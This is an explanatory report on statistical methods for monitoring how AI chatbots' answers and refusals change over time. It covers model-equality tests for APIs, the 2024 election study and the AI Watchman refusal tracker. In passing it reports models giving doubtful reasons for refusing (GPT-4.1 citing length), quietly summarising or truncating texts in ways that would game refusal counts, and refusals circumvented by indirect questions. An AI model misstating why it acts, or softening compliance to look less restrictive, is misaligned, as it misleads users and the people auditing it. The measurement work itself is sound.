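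d_t = 1 − (e_t · ē) / (‖e_t‖ ‖ē‖)

The cosine distance compares e_t, the embedding of the answer on day t, with ē, the average embedding. It is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The size of a distance means little by itself, so researchers look for shifts in the distance over time, usually averaged over a group of questions.

Comparing each answer with the average of the whole study can hide a lasting change. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and an answer changes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) during a ten-day study. If it changes after the eighth day, the distance from the average jumps from 0.01 to 0.13. If it changes after the fifth, the average lies exactly halfway between the two answers, and the distance is 0.05 on all ten days. Researchers can avoid this by comparing answers with the average of a fixed opening period instead.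 The distance then rises from 0 to 0.2 whenever the answer changes after that period, and they can calculate it before the study ends.

Embeddings can also miss some of the changes that matter most in news. "The crew left after the passengers" and "The crew left before the passengers" differ by only one word, so their embeddings may be very close. In a 300-word answer about the ferry, one reversed fact will move the embedding even less. Yet a change in style can move it a lot. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet began opening its refusals to forecast the 2024 vote with an apology, Cen and colleagues saw a statistically significant shift, although the old and new answers meant much the same.

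Cutting off long answers can also hide changes. Cen and colleagues limited answer length to save money, and many answers from models with search ended before they got past restating the question, which made them look artificially alike.

Embedding distance is therefore best for choosing which answers to read. Someone should read the answers whose embeddings changed most and a random sample of those whose embeddings hardly changed. For facts that can be extracted, such as a death toll or a yes-or-no answer, it is better to track the fact directly. The monitor should also use an embedding model that works in all the languages it covers. Cen and colleagues' model was suitable only for English. The monitor should keep the same model throughout, or recalculate the embeddings of stored answers when the model changes.

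### Testing whether the model behind an API has changed

A monitor that requests a pinned version of a model relies on the company to keep serving that version. To save money, the company may instead serve a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. It may also change the software around the model. The monitor can check for such changes by comparing a new sample of answers with an old one.

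Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used method. They gave a model 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collected about ten answers to each. To compare two answers, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If nothing has changed, an old answer should match a new one as often as two old answers match each other. The test statistic is

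(average match within old) + (average match within new) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

If all three averages are 20 tokens, the result is 0. If old and new answers match at only 15 positions on average, it is 10. To check whether 10 could be due to chance, the researchers can use a permutation test, in which they mix the two samples, split them at random many times and recalculate the result for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 10 or more, they conclude that the samples come from different distributions.

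In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test detected the alteration at a median rate of 77.4% across cases. Gao and colleagues then examined 31 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but auditing one endpoint every hour at a dollar each time would cost nearly $9,000 a year.

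Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of requests to one per prompt in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They rank the API's answer among many answers from their own copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes it harder for a company to recognise the test and route it to the genuine model. The method needs a local copy, so it works for Llama but not for Claude or Gemini.

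Newer methods get more information out of a single token, because some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of these probabilities. They average each token's values over repeated requests, take the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and run a permutation test. Batching makes the probabilities fluctuate, but around a stable average, so the test can detect even a very small change to the model.

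*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI companies, also returned token probabilities. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely start of the answer. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears. To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints.

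Both groups tested their methods on small open models that they had altered slightly, for example by a few steps of extra training. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
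| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First tokens of answers to 5 prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices, with the samples for each test spread over many hours. The figures for border inputs come from a later test with more models, so the small gap between the last two rows means little. The cost advantage over the older methods is too large for the difference in tests to matter.

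Three samples of a border input are weak evidence alone. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same one 25% of the time (2 × (½)³), which could be mistaken for a broken tie. With ten requests, this happens only 0.2% of the time. In live monitoring, the researchers combined up to five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found eight changes among 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company Together AI had redirected an old Mistral model's name to a different model.

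Log-probability tracking detected 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers wrote to four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details. With so few confirmations, nobody can calculate how many alarms were false. Companies can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there.

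*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects 800 very short answers at a time, converts them to embeddings, and compares the distribution of the embeddings with an earlier one. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, quantization and different server software in the first round after the change. It took 18 rounds to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it flagged a change at the company Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

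That alarm was correct, but it did not mean that the model had changed. Tests differ in what they count as a change. *AgentProv* (2026) applied three tests to the same nine endpoints, and the tests accepted seven, two and one as genuine. Some endpoints had hidden system prompts, which alter the wording of answers and can set off a test even if the model is the same. A new system prompt matters to a news monitor, so a test that reacts to one is useful, provided nobody reports the result as a new model.

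Partial changes are harder to detect. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) replaced some or all of one model's turns in a conversation with turns written by another model. After eight turns, its test detected the substitution every time if all the turns came from the other model, but only about 35% of the time if a quarter did. If a company sends some of its traffic to a cheaper model at busy hours, the change could go unnoticed for a while.

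None of these tests measures whether news answers have become better or worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and the difference in accuracy on coding tasks (R² = 0.39). The tests also leave out the search tool, and the cheapest ones need settings that the consumer apps don't offer. They are useful to a news monitor as an inexpensive trigger. If one detects a change, the monitor can run its full set of questions that day instead of waiting for the next round.

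### Many topics, repeated looks and late alarms

A monitor that runs many statistical tests will report some changes that didn't happen. AI Watchman follows 421 topics every two weeks, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. If a monitor of that size tested each topic at the usual 5% significance level, it would produce about 21 false alarms per round, or nearly 550 a year, even if no company changed anything.

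The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A change in a topic then counts only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large when nothing has changed, is below 0.00012. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a round to 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given change, the monitor needs about 2.8 times as many answers. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, for example, takes about 1,900 answers per topic in each period instead of 680.

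The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually a better choice if someone will read the answers behind each alarm, because some false alarms are then tolerable. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.10 / 421. They flag that topic and all those before it. They can flag ten topics, for instance, only if the tenth p-value is 0.0024 or less. On average, no more than about one in ten of the flagged topics will be a false alarm.

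Grouping topics into categories also makes small changes easier to detect. If a company tightens its filter on elections, refusals may rise slightly on eight election topics without any of them standing out. Averaging the eight reduces independent noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and testing only 52 categories requires a smaller correction for multiple comparisons than testing every topic. The average would hide a change confined to one topic, so a monitor needs to test both topics and categories. If dozens of unrelated topics shift on the same day, the cause is probably a new model or a fault in the monitor's own software.

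Repeatedly testing the same series also makes false alarms more likely. Thirty independent tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one. Li reports a 75% false-alarm rate for ordinary tests repeated after every new score.

E-values let researchers check for a change as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as the winnings of someone who bets that something has changed, in a game that is fair if nothing has. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and suspects that the error rate has risen from 12% to 14%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.14/0.12, or 1.17, and each right answer by 0.86/0.88, or 0.98. If the rate is still 12%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. If the rate is 14%, the bettor reaches $20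 after about 1,650 answers, or less than three days at 625 answers a day.

A monitor may run for months before anything changes. After 30 days without a change, the bettor will typically have less than a trillionth of a dollar left and will need about a month of bad answers to win back the losses. Versions of this method called e-detectors solve the problem by repeatedly starting new bets, much as the cumulative sum does by never falling below zero. They no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and instead control the average time between false alarms.

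Every alarm involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. For the cumulative sum with an average of 12% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm level | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a two-point rise | Days to detect a one-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 340 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 6.5 | 940 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 7.8 | 2,570 | 6.4 | 20 |

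Raising the level from 5.2 to 7.8 makes false alarms more than seven times rarer and delays detecting a two-point rise by only two days. This trade-off is worthwhile for a monitor with hundreds of topics. Running 421 separate sums at the middle level would produce a false alarm about every other round.

The delay is counted in rounds, so a monitor that runs every two weeks, with the same noise in each round, would take about ten weeks to detect the two-point rise. That could be most of an election campaign. Collecting more answers per round shortens the delay, and so does cheaper grading. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a small number of human grades with many from a language model, which significantly reduced the average time to an alarm. The alarm came sooner when the grading model was more accurate.

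Researchers can also ask extra questions as soon as the answers on a topic seem to have changed. If they use ordinary statistical tests, this raises the false-alarm rate, because they collect more data only where chance has already produced an odd result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to keep the false-alarm rate within a set limit, even when auditors choose each new question based on earlier answers and stop whenever they like.

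## Two university monitors and what they detected

Two academic teams have monitored how language models handle political subjects and published their findings. Cen and colleagues, at MIT and Stanford, followed the 2024 US presidential election for nearly four months. Danaé Metaxa's group built AI Watchman, which has tracked refusals on social issues since 2025. Both recorded sudden changes, most of which nobody has explained. Both teams used APIs rather than the consumer apps, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

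### The 2024 election study

From 23 July to 12 November 2024, Cen and colleagues asked 12 models a fixed set of questions almost every day. They wrote 573 questions and worded each in 22 ways, which made 12,606 prompts. One wording was the question alone. Ten added an instruction or request, such as to cite sources, and eleven stated something about the user, such as "I am a Republican".

The study used control questions of two kinds:

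| Type | Questions | Example | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 158 | What is the Electoral College? | A change in the model |
| Exogenous | 415 | How will Ohio vote? | A change in the model or in the election |
| Baseline | 32 | Arithmetic and medical questions from standard tests | A change in the model unrelated to elections |

Almost half of the 573 election questions were requests for forecasts of the vote or of exit polls. Voters probably ask for forecasts less often than they ask where a candidate stands on immigration.

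Eight of the models had no web access: three versions of Claude, four of GPT, and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Perplexity's model had its own search. The other three models with search were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which the researchers connected to Google. This let them compare each of the three with and without search. They left out the consumer apps because usage limits were tight and personalization was hard to switch off. To keep earlier chats from affecting the answers, they would have had to open new accounts every day.

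The researchers paid $33,482, and OpenAI and Google contributed $11,300 in credits. The public dataset contains more than 16 million answers, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an account by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Including the credits, each answer cost about 0.3 cents.

Most of that money went on the extra wordings, which showed that answers depend on who seems to be asking. Gemini 1.0 Pro reacted most to the user's stated identity, and GPT-4 generally reacted least. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to party. But the researchers used only the bare questions, less than 5% of the prompts, to look for changes over time, and they asked each one once a day. For about the same price, they could have asked every question 22 times in the same words and measured the noise floor directly.

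### Sudden shifts on three dates

The researchers used embeddings to track how far each day's answer was from the average answer. They found step changes among the models without search on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October.

Only the last has a known cause. Between 2 and 3 October, OpenAI switched the general name gpt-4o from its May version to its August version. GPT-4o's answers shifted and the other models' did not, as expected if the monitor works. However, another passage in the paper is inconsistent with this, saying that the 2 October step appeared in GPT-4o with search but not in the version without it. The discrepancy may arise because the two passages group the questions differently.

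The 24 September shift shows a weakness in the division of questions into exogenous and endogenous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted on the exogenous questions but not on the endogenous ones. The model had no web access, so it could not have learned of events in the campaign, yet by the study's logic this pattern could point to such events.

Besides their connection to the news, the questions differed in how much judgement they required. Most of the exogenous ones asked for forecasts, which Claude sometimes gave and sometimes declined to give. A small change in the model, or in how the software sent the question, could change whether Claude gave a forecast. The Electoral College question has a standard answer, which such changes are much less likely to affect. Control questions should therefore require about as much judgement as the news questions they accompany.

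The changes in wording were mild. On 24 September, Claude declined to predict the vote by income. The next day it declined again, but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican. Another answer first referred to Kamala Harris's "net unfavorable rating" and later to "the challenges she faces in public perception". The researchers suggest that this may indicate a changed view of how likable Harris was, but one reworded clause is weak evidence for that.

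### What happened on 3 September?

The shift on 3 September is the hardest to explain because it affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Rival companies do not normally replace their models on the same day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was pinned to its 20 June version, so a new release should not have affected it.

Anthropic and OpenAI may both have tightened their election safeguards two months before the vote. That might explain why the shift was prominent in forecasts and exit-poll questions but not in questions about the election process. A pinned model name doesn't rule this out, since a company can change its filters or server software without changing the model. But for this to explain the shift on 3 September, both companies would have had to make an unannounced change on the same day.

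The other possibility is that something changed in the monitor. According to a footnote in the paper, Perplexity's model changed versions on 3 September. If the researchers edited their software that day to request the new version, they may also have altered a system prompt, a setting or a software library. They queried Perplexity in the same way as the models without search, so one accidental change could have affected Claude and GPT at the same time.

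The versions with search used different software, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the 3 September step when connected to Google. If the companies had changed the models, these versions should probably have shifted too. The researchers think Claude with search showed no steps because they limited answer length, which made many answers look alike. They may be right, but a fault confined to the software used without search would produce the same pattern.

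The results for Gemini 1.0 Pro are evidence against a fault in the monitor. The model had no search function and the researchers queried it with the same software, yet its results showed no sudden shift. However, its answers were noisy enough that they could have hidden a small one. The evidence is inconclusive, but a fault in the monitor is at least as plausible as two companies acting at the same time.

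Cen and colleagues write that the cause is unclear and do not discuss this possibility. MIT CSAIL says some of the steps appeared "spontaneously" and hint at changes in training, safeguards or deployment, but does not mention the monitor itself as a possible cause. A log of the researchers' software changes would probably resolve the question. The public dataset could also help, because new election safeguards would be an unlikely cause if the style of the answers to the arithmetic questions changed in the same week.

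### Cut-off answers and misleading bands

The researchers told the models to answer in 100 words or fewer and cut every answer off at 128 tokens, or roughly 95 English words. An answer within the word limit could therefore still lose its ending. The paper quotes an answer about healthcare that stops at "Medicare for All has gained traction among progressive".

The limit may even have caused a step change. Around 11 October, the answers from GPT-4o with search shifted on both endogenous and exogenous questions. The researchers read the answers and found that more were incomplete than before. The model may simply have started writing longer introductions, which pushed the substance past the cut-off.

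The charts also show a shaded band of two standard errors on either side of each average. Readers could easily mistake this for a 95% confidence interval, but the researchers warn that it is not one. The band reflects how much the questions in a group differed from each other, while a confidence interval would have to reflect how much the result might vary by chance. The bands therefore cannot establish that the September shifts are statistically significant, as the paper calls them. Better evidence for the shifts is that the new wording persisted from day to day and appeared in answers to many questions.

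### Candidates and forecasts

The study also compared how models described the candidates before and after Harris's nomination on 5 August. Joe Biden's share of the scores fell for every trait except "incompetent". The researchers say this does not show that the nomination had an effect. One reason for caution is that the earlier period lasted two weeks, while the later one lasted fourteen and included all three step changes.

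Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred forecasts from the models' answers to the exit-poll questions. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of Trump voters, 30% of Harris voters and 50% of all voters will call crime an important factor. Those figures are consistent only if the two candidates have equal support. GPT-4o's answers implied more support for Trump on questions about the federal government, and more for the Democrats on questions about education or immigration. Indirect questions can therefore get around a refusal, but the forecasts they produce may not be stable.

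The study detected changes in what models wrote about the election, but none of these analyses measured the accuracy of the answers, so the results cannot show whether voters would have received better or worse information in October than in July.

### AI Watchman

AI Watchman is narrower and measures whether a model will repeat a text when asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes how the researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched each topic to as many as ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 different pages in total, and machine-translated each page into Chinese. They saved one version of every page so that later edits to Wikipedia cannot affect the results.

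Every two weeks, the software sends GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model the words "repeat after me:" followed by each text. Every week, it also submits the texts to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that labels text as harmful or harmless. Because a chatbot's right response is always to repeat the text, the researchers need no dated answer key. But few people use chatbots this way, and a model that won't copy out a long article about abortion may still answer a question about it.

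To recognise refusals, the researchers read the first round of each model's responses and listed typical phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but". The software then counts every response that contains one of these phrases or a content-related error message. From mid-August 2025, if a GPT model's response said a text was too long, the software resubmitted only its first 19,000 characters. If that also produced a refusal, the software counted it, whatever the stated reason.

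| System | Refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

Most of the gap between GPT-4.1's and GPT-5's refusal rates comes from refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, GPT-4.1's rate would be about 1.2% and GPT-5's about 1.1%. The gap therefore may not reflect a large relaxation of OpenAI's policy, although OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less. The researchers doubt that length was always the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet repeated more than 380 longer texts.

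GPT-5 also avoids some requests without explicitly refusing. It may summarise the text, remove parts of it, or stop halfway and offer to continue. AI Watchman does not count these responses because detecting them reliably required too much manual review. A company could therefore lower its measured refusal rate by training a model to respond in these ways instead of refusing explicitly.

DeepSeek's responses about Taiwan are an example. In February 2025, the model refused to repeat a passage about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. In April, it replaced the English passage with a statement that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". A monitor that counted refusal phrases would record this change as an improvement.

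The companies differed most clearly on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek refused about 31% of these texts in both languages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. This result is much stronger evidence than the short-lived rises described below because it is similar across languages and doesn't depend on one or two pages.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint also flagged the Chinese topics more than any others, but mostly for violence, which accounted for 81.5% of all its flags. It flagged many neutral accounts of violent events as harmful, along with articles about police dramas and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

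### Incomplete rounds and unstable refusals

A complete round has 3,774 items, more than the number of pages because some pages belong to several topics. Some rounds stopped short:

| Model | Date in 2025 | Items | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 August | 2,650 | 95 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 August | 3,774 | 183 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 September | 3,774 | 194 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15 August | 3,774 | 29 | 0.8% |
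| GPT-5 | 29 August | 2,650 | 28 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2 September | 3,774 | 44 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek, English | 14 August | 3,774 | 96 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek, English | 29 August | 1,480 | 69 | 4.7% |

DeepSeek had refused between 94 and 98 items in every complete round since June. The 69 refusals on 29 August fit that pattern if most of the missing texts were ones it normally repeats, which could explain why its refusal rate appears to have nearly doubled in two weeks. A monitor should compare only the texts that appear in both rounds.

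The models also differed in how consistently they treated the same text. Over the study, DeepSeek switched between repeating and refusing on only seven of the English texts, while GPT-4.1 switched on 173 and GPT-5 on 62. GPT-5 never refused more than 44 items in a round, so many of its refusals must have occurred in some rounds but not others. One attempt per text is enough to track DeepSeek's refusals but is weak evidence for claims about GPT-5.

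### Israel and abortion

AI Watchman's two best-known findings concern subjects that were in the news. One is that GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while negotiators were discussing a ceasefire in Gaza. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have responded to outside pressure over content about Israel.

A topic has at most ten pages, so the rise amounts to about four pages. It is measured from GPT-4.1's incomplete round, and the paper reports no repeated tests of the Israel texts. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August, showed no such rise, and neither did the moderation endpoint. Changing only the older model would be an odd way to restrict what the public read about Israel. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model first, but they have no direct evidence of this.

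GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% in the round dated 2 September. Two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", accounted for the whole increase. At the time, Texas legislators were debating a bill to let private citizens sue people who supply abortion pills, and they passed it on 3 September. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30%, or three pages.

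This time the researchers repeated some of the requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each:

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

AI Watchman had recorded that GPT-4.1 accepted the page "Anti-abortion movements", but in the repeated test the model refused to copy it three times out of four. The researchers think such pages lie close to the boundary between what the model accepts and refuses.

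The repeated test suggests that GPT-4.1 really changed, but it is not conclusive. If the model had always refused the page "Abortion" 88% of the time, it would have had only a 1.4% chance (0.12²) of repeating the page in both complete rounds before the rise. But the researchers chose this page because its result had changed, and among thousands of texts a few will change by chance. They had no 100-attempt test from August for comparison. They also did not report a repeated test of GPT-5, the model whose rise coincided with the vote in Texas.

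The only evidence for a link to the bill is timing, which is approximate because AI Watchman dates each response by when its batch finished, and a full round of queries takes about ten days. GPT-5 also cited medical rather than political reasons for refusing, including "potentially dangerous procedural details" and instructions or dosages. A model's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence, but a stricter medical filter would explain these responses just as well as a reaction to Texas politics.

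Coincidences of this kind are likely. The topics come from an organisation that studies subjects of public concern, so almost any topic that shifts will have been in the news recently. To test the link properly, researchers would have to name the events in advance, then check whether refusals rise more often after them than in other weeks.

### What the project has published since

Metaxa and Engler gave a more cautious account in August 2026. They write that refusals on Israel "may have" increased, and they report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level a week later. They add that the data cannot prove a causal link. The quick return is consistent with a temporary filter, or with two borderline pages happening to get refusals in the same round.

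AI Watchman has become part of a larger effort. Penn MEDIATED, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Engler directs, announced a project on language models and civic discourse on its blog, *A MEDIATED Feed*. The project's online catalogue listed 71 research papers at the time. The centre also advertised for an engineer to develop its monitoring software, including AI Watchman, with partners at Princeton. AI Watchman's public website lets readers open the responses behind each line on its charts, so they can see when a sharp rise comes from only two pages.

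Repeating every request would be expensive. The original paper estimates that weekly rounds without repeats would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and making twenty attempts at each text would cost twenty times as much. Following up an alarm is much cheaper. A full round cost about $55 with GPT-4.1 and at most $210 with GPT-5, so 100 attempts at a page of average length would cost less than $2 with GPT-4.1 and less than $7 with GPT-5. The monitor could also make twenty attempts at a few borderline pages in every round, which would provide the earlier measurements that were missing when the abortion refusals rose.

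## Comparing model versions and finding the cause of a change

AI Watchman's records show that GPT-5 refused more texts about abortion in September 2025, but not why. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time. The model is the easiest thing to change if the company still offers the old version.

### Asking both versions in the same hour

While both versions are available, a monitor should send each question to both within the same hour, preferably the same minute, using the same instructions and settings and a new conversation each time. The news and the web are then almost identical for the two versions, so they can explain little of any difference between their answers. Whoever grades the answers should not know which version wrote them.

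Suppose a monitor does this with 200 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 146 | 24 | 170 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 78%. The 166 questions on which both versions got the same grade give no information about which is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of the other 34 questions would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how lopsided the tosses are:

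χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 5.76

Here b is the number of questions that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. If the versions were equally accurate, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 5.76 counts as significant (p = 0.016). An exact calculation is safer when so few questions changed, and it gives p = 0.024. The evidence is not overwhelming, because a split of 23 to 11 would have given p = 0.058, so regrading two answers could make the difference no longer significant. The 95% confidence interval for the seven-point fall runs from about 1 to 13 points.

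Pairing the answers still helps a lot. If the monitor had asked each version a different set of 200 questions and got the same scores, 85% and 78%, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

The test assumes the results for different questions are independent, so if several questions concern the same story, the monitor should analyse the results by story instead of by question. It also detects only a net change in accuracy. If 40 answers changed from correct to incorrect and 40 changed from incorrect to correct, χ² would be zero, even though the new version had given many users different answers. The monitor should compare those 80 changes with the old version's noise floor to judge whether 80 is a lot.

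Usage limits in the consumer apps can spoil the comparison. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit with GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026. A monitor that sent 200 questions in an hour could have started the round with one model and finished it with another. Sending the questions in random order, and in batches below the limit, reduces this risk.

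### When the old version has gone

If a monitor last questions the old version on Friday and first questions the new one on Monday, it can still compare their answers to the same questions. But the answers are three days apart, and any effect of the news in between looks like an effect of the new version. Control questions can show whether the model's general behaviour has changed, but they cannot show how the old version would have answered questions about Monday's news.

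The time available to compare two versions can be short, or there can be none. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT on 5 March 2026 and removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March, which left six days to compare them in the app. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. Only a monitor that had already asked its questions that week would have had earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

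### Crossing models with pages

Asking both versions of a model the same questions at the same time shows how much the model matters, but not how much of a fall in accuracy over several months came from changes in the pages the chatbot retrieved. Researchers can measure this if they saved the retrieved pages at the start and end of the period. With search turned off, they give each version every question twice, once with the old pages and once with the new ones. The answers should already have been settled at the start of the period, because old pages cannot contain, for example, a death toll announced later.

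Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Old pages | New pages |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 80% |
| New model | 88% | 79% |

Accuracy fell by 11 points, from 90% to 79%. Changing only the model lowers accuracy by two points with the old pages and one with the new ones, an average of 1.5. Changing only the pages lowers it by ten points with the old model and nine with the new one, an average of 9.5. The two averages add up to 11, so the pages account for most of the fall.

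Measured separately, the model change lowered the score by 2 points and the new pages lowered it by 10. The total of 12 is one point more than the drop when both changed together, probably because some questions fail under either change and the combined drop counts them only once. With a few hundred questions, though, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. So could the model's two-point effect, since the standard error of the difference in the McNemar example was almost three points. The ten-point drop from the new pages is much too large to attribute to chance.

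Averages are misleading when a fault appears only when both changes are made together. If three of the combinations scored 90% and the new model with the new pages scored 70%, the same calculation would attribute a ten-point drop to each change, even though neither change alone lowered the score. This could happen if the new pages included a satirical site that the old model ignored and the new one quoted as fact. Researchers should therefore publish all four scores.

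Saved pages also help when the company has withdrawn the old model. The monitor then cannot get one of the four scores, that of the old model with the new pages. It already has the old model's 90% with the old pages, and it can still run the new model on both sets. It would find that the score fell two points when the new model replaced the old one on the old pages, and nine more when the new model was given the new pages. It could not check whether the two changes affected each other, but it would know which mattered more. If it had saved only its scores, it would have 90% and 79% and could not work out how much of the drop came from each change.

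The pages in this experiment depend partly on the model, because it writes the search queries. A new model may write vaguer queries and find worse pages even if the web hasn't changed. If the monitor has saved the old queries, it can run them again on the later date. If they still find good pages, the new queries are probably the cause. Outsiders usually have to use a public search engine for this, which may return different results from the chatbot's own search tool.

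### Working without saved pages

A consumer app normally chooses its own sources. Researchers can paste saved articles into a question, but the model may treat pasted text differently from search results. Researchers can also make three less direct comparisons.

One way to check whether new web pages caused a change is to ask some questions with search off. If these answers change, new pages cannot be the reason. The questions should concern events before the model's training cutoff, because otherwise the answers will mainly show that the model lacks the information. Control questions serve a similar purpose with search on. The last method is to compare the chatbot with others that have not been updated, since they are asked about the same news and can search much of the same web.

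| Updated chatbot, search on | Updated chatbot, search off | Other chatbots, search on | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Same | New model, system prompt or filter |
| Worse | Same | Same | The chatbot's search tool, or a publisher blocking its crawler |
| Worse | Same | Worse | Harder news or worse pages |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | A fault in the monitor or its grading |

The last row gives a reason to look for software changes when several companies' models shift on the same day, as they did in the 2024 election study.

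Comparison with other chatbots can also give a rough estimate of an update's effect. If the updated chatbot's score falls from 90% to 79% while the average for three others falls from 86% to 78%, the news or the pages probably lowered every chatbot's score by about eight points, and the update lowered this one's by another three. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the scores would have moved together without the update, and a monitor can check whether they did so in earlier months. It fails if a publisher blocks only one company's crawler that week, or if the other companies also changed their products without announcing it.

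None of these comparisons can show whether a change came from a new model or a new system prompt. To find out, researchers need the company's own records or a comparison between the app and a pinned version of the model in the API.

### What happened to GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison of two versions appeared in July 2023, when many users were complaining that ChatGPT had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both dated versions were available through the API, and the tests did not use search, so neither the news nor the web could explain the differences. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. A revised version added more tasks, with these results for GPT-4:

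| Task and measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones, correct | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
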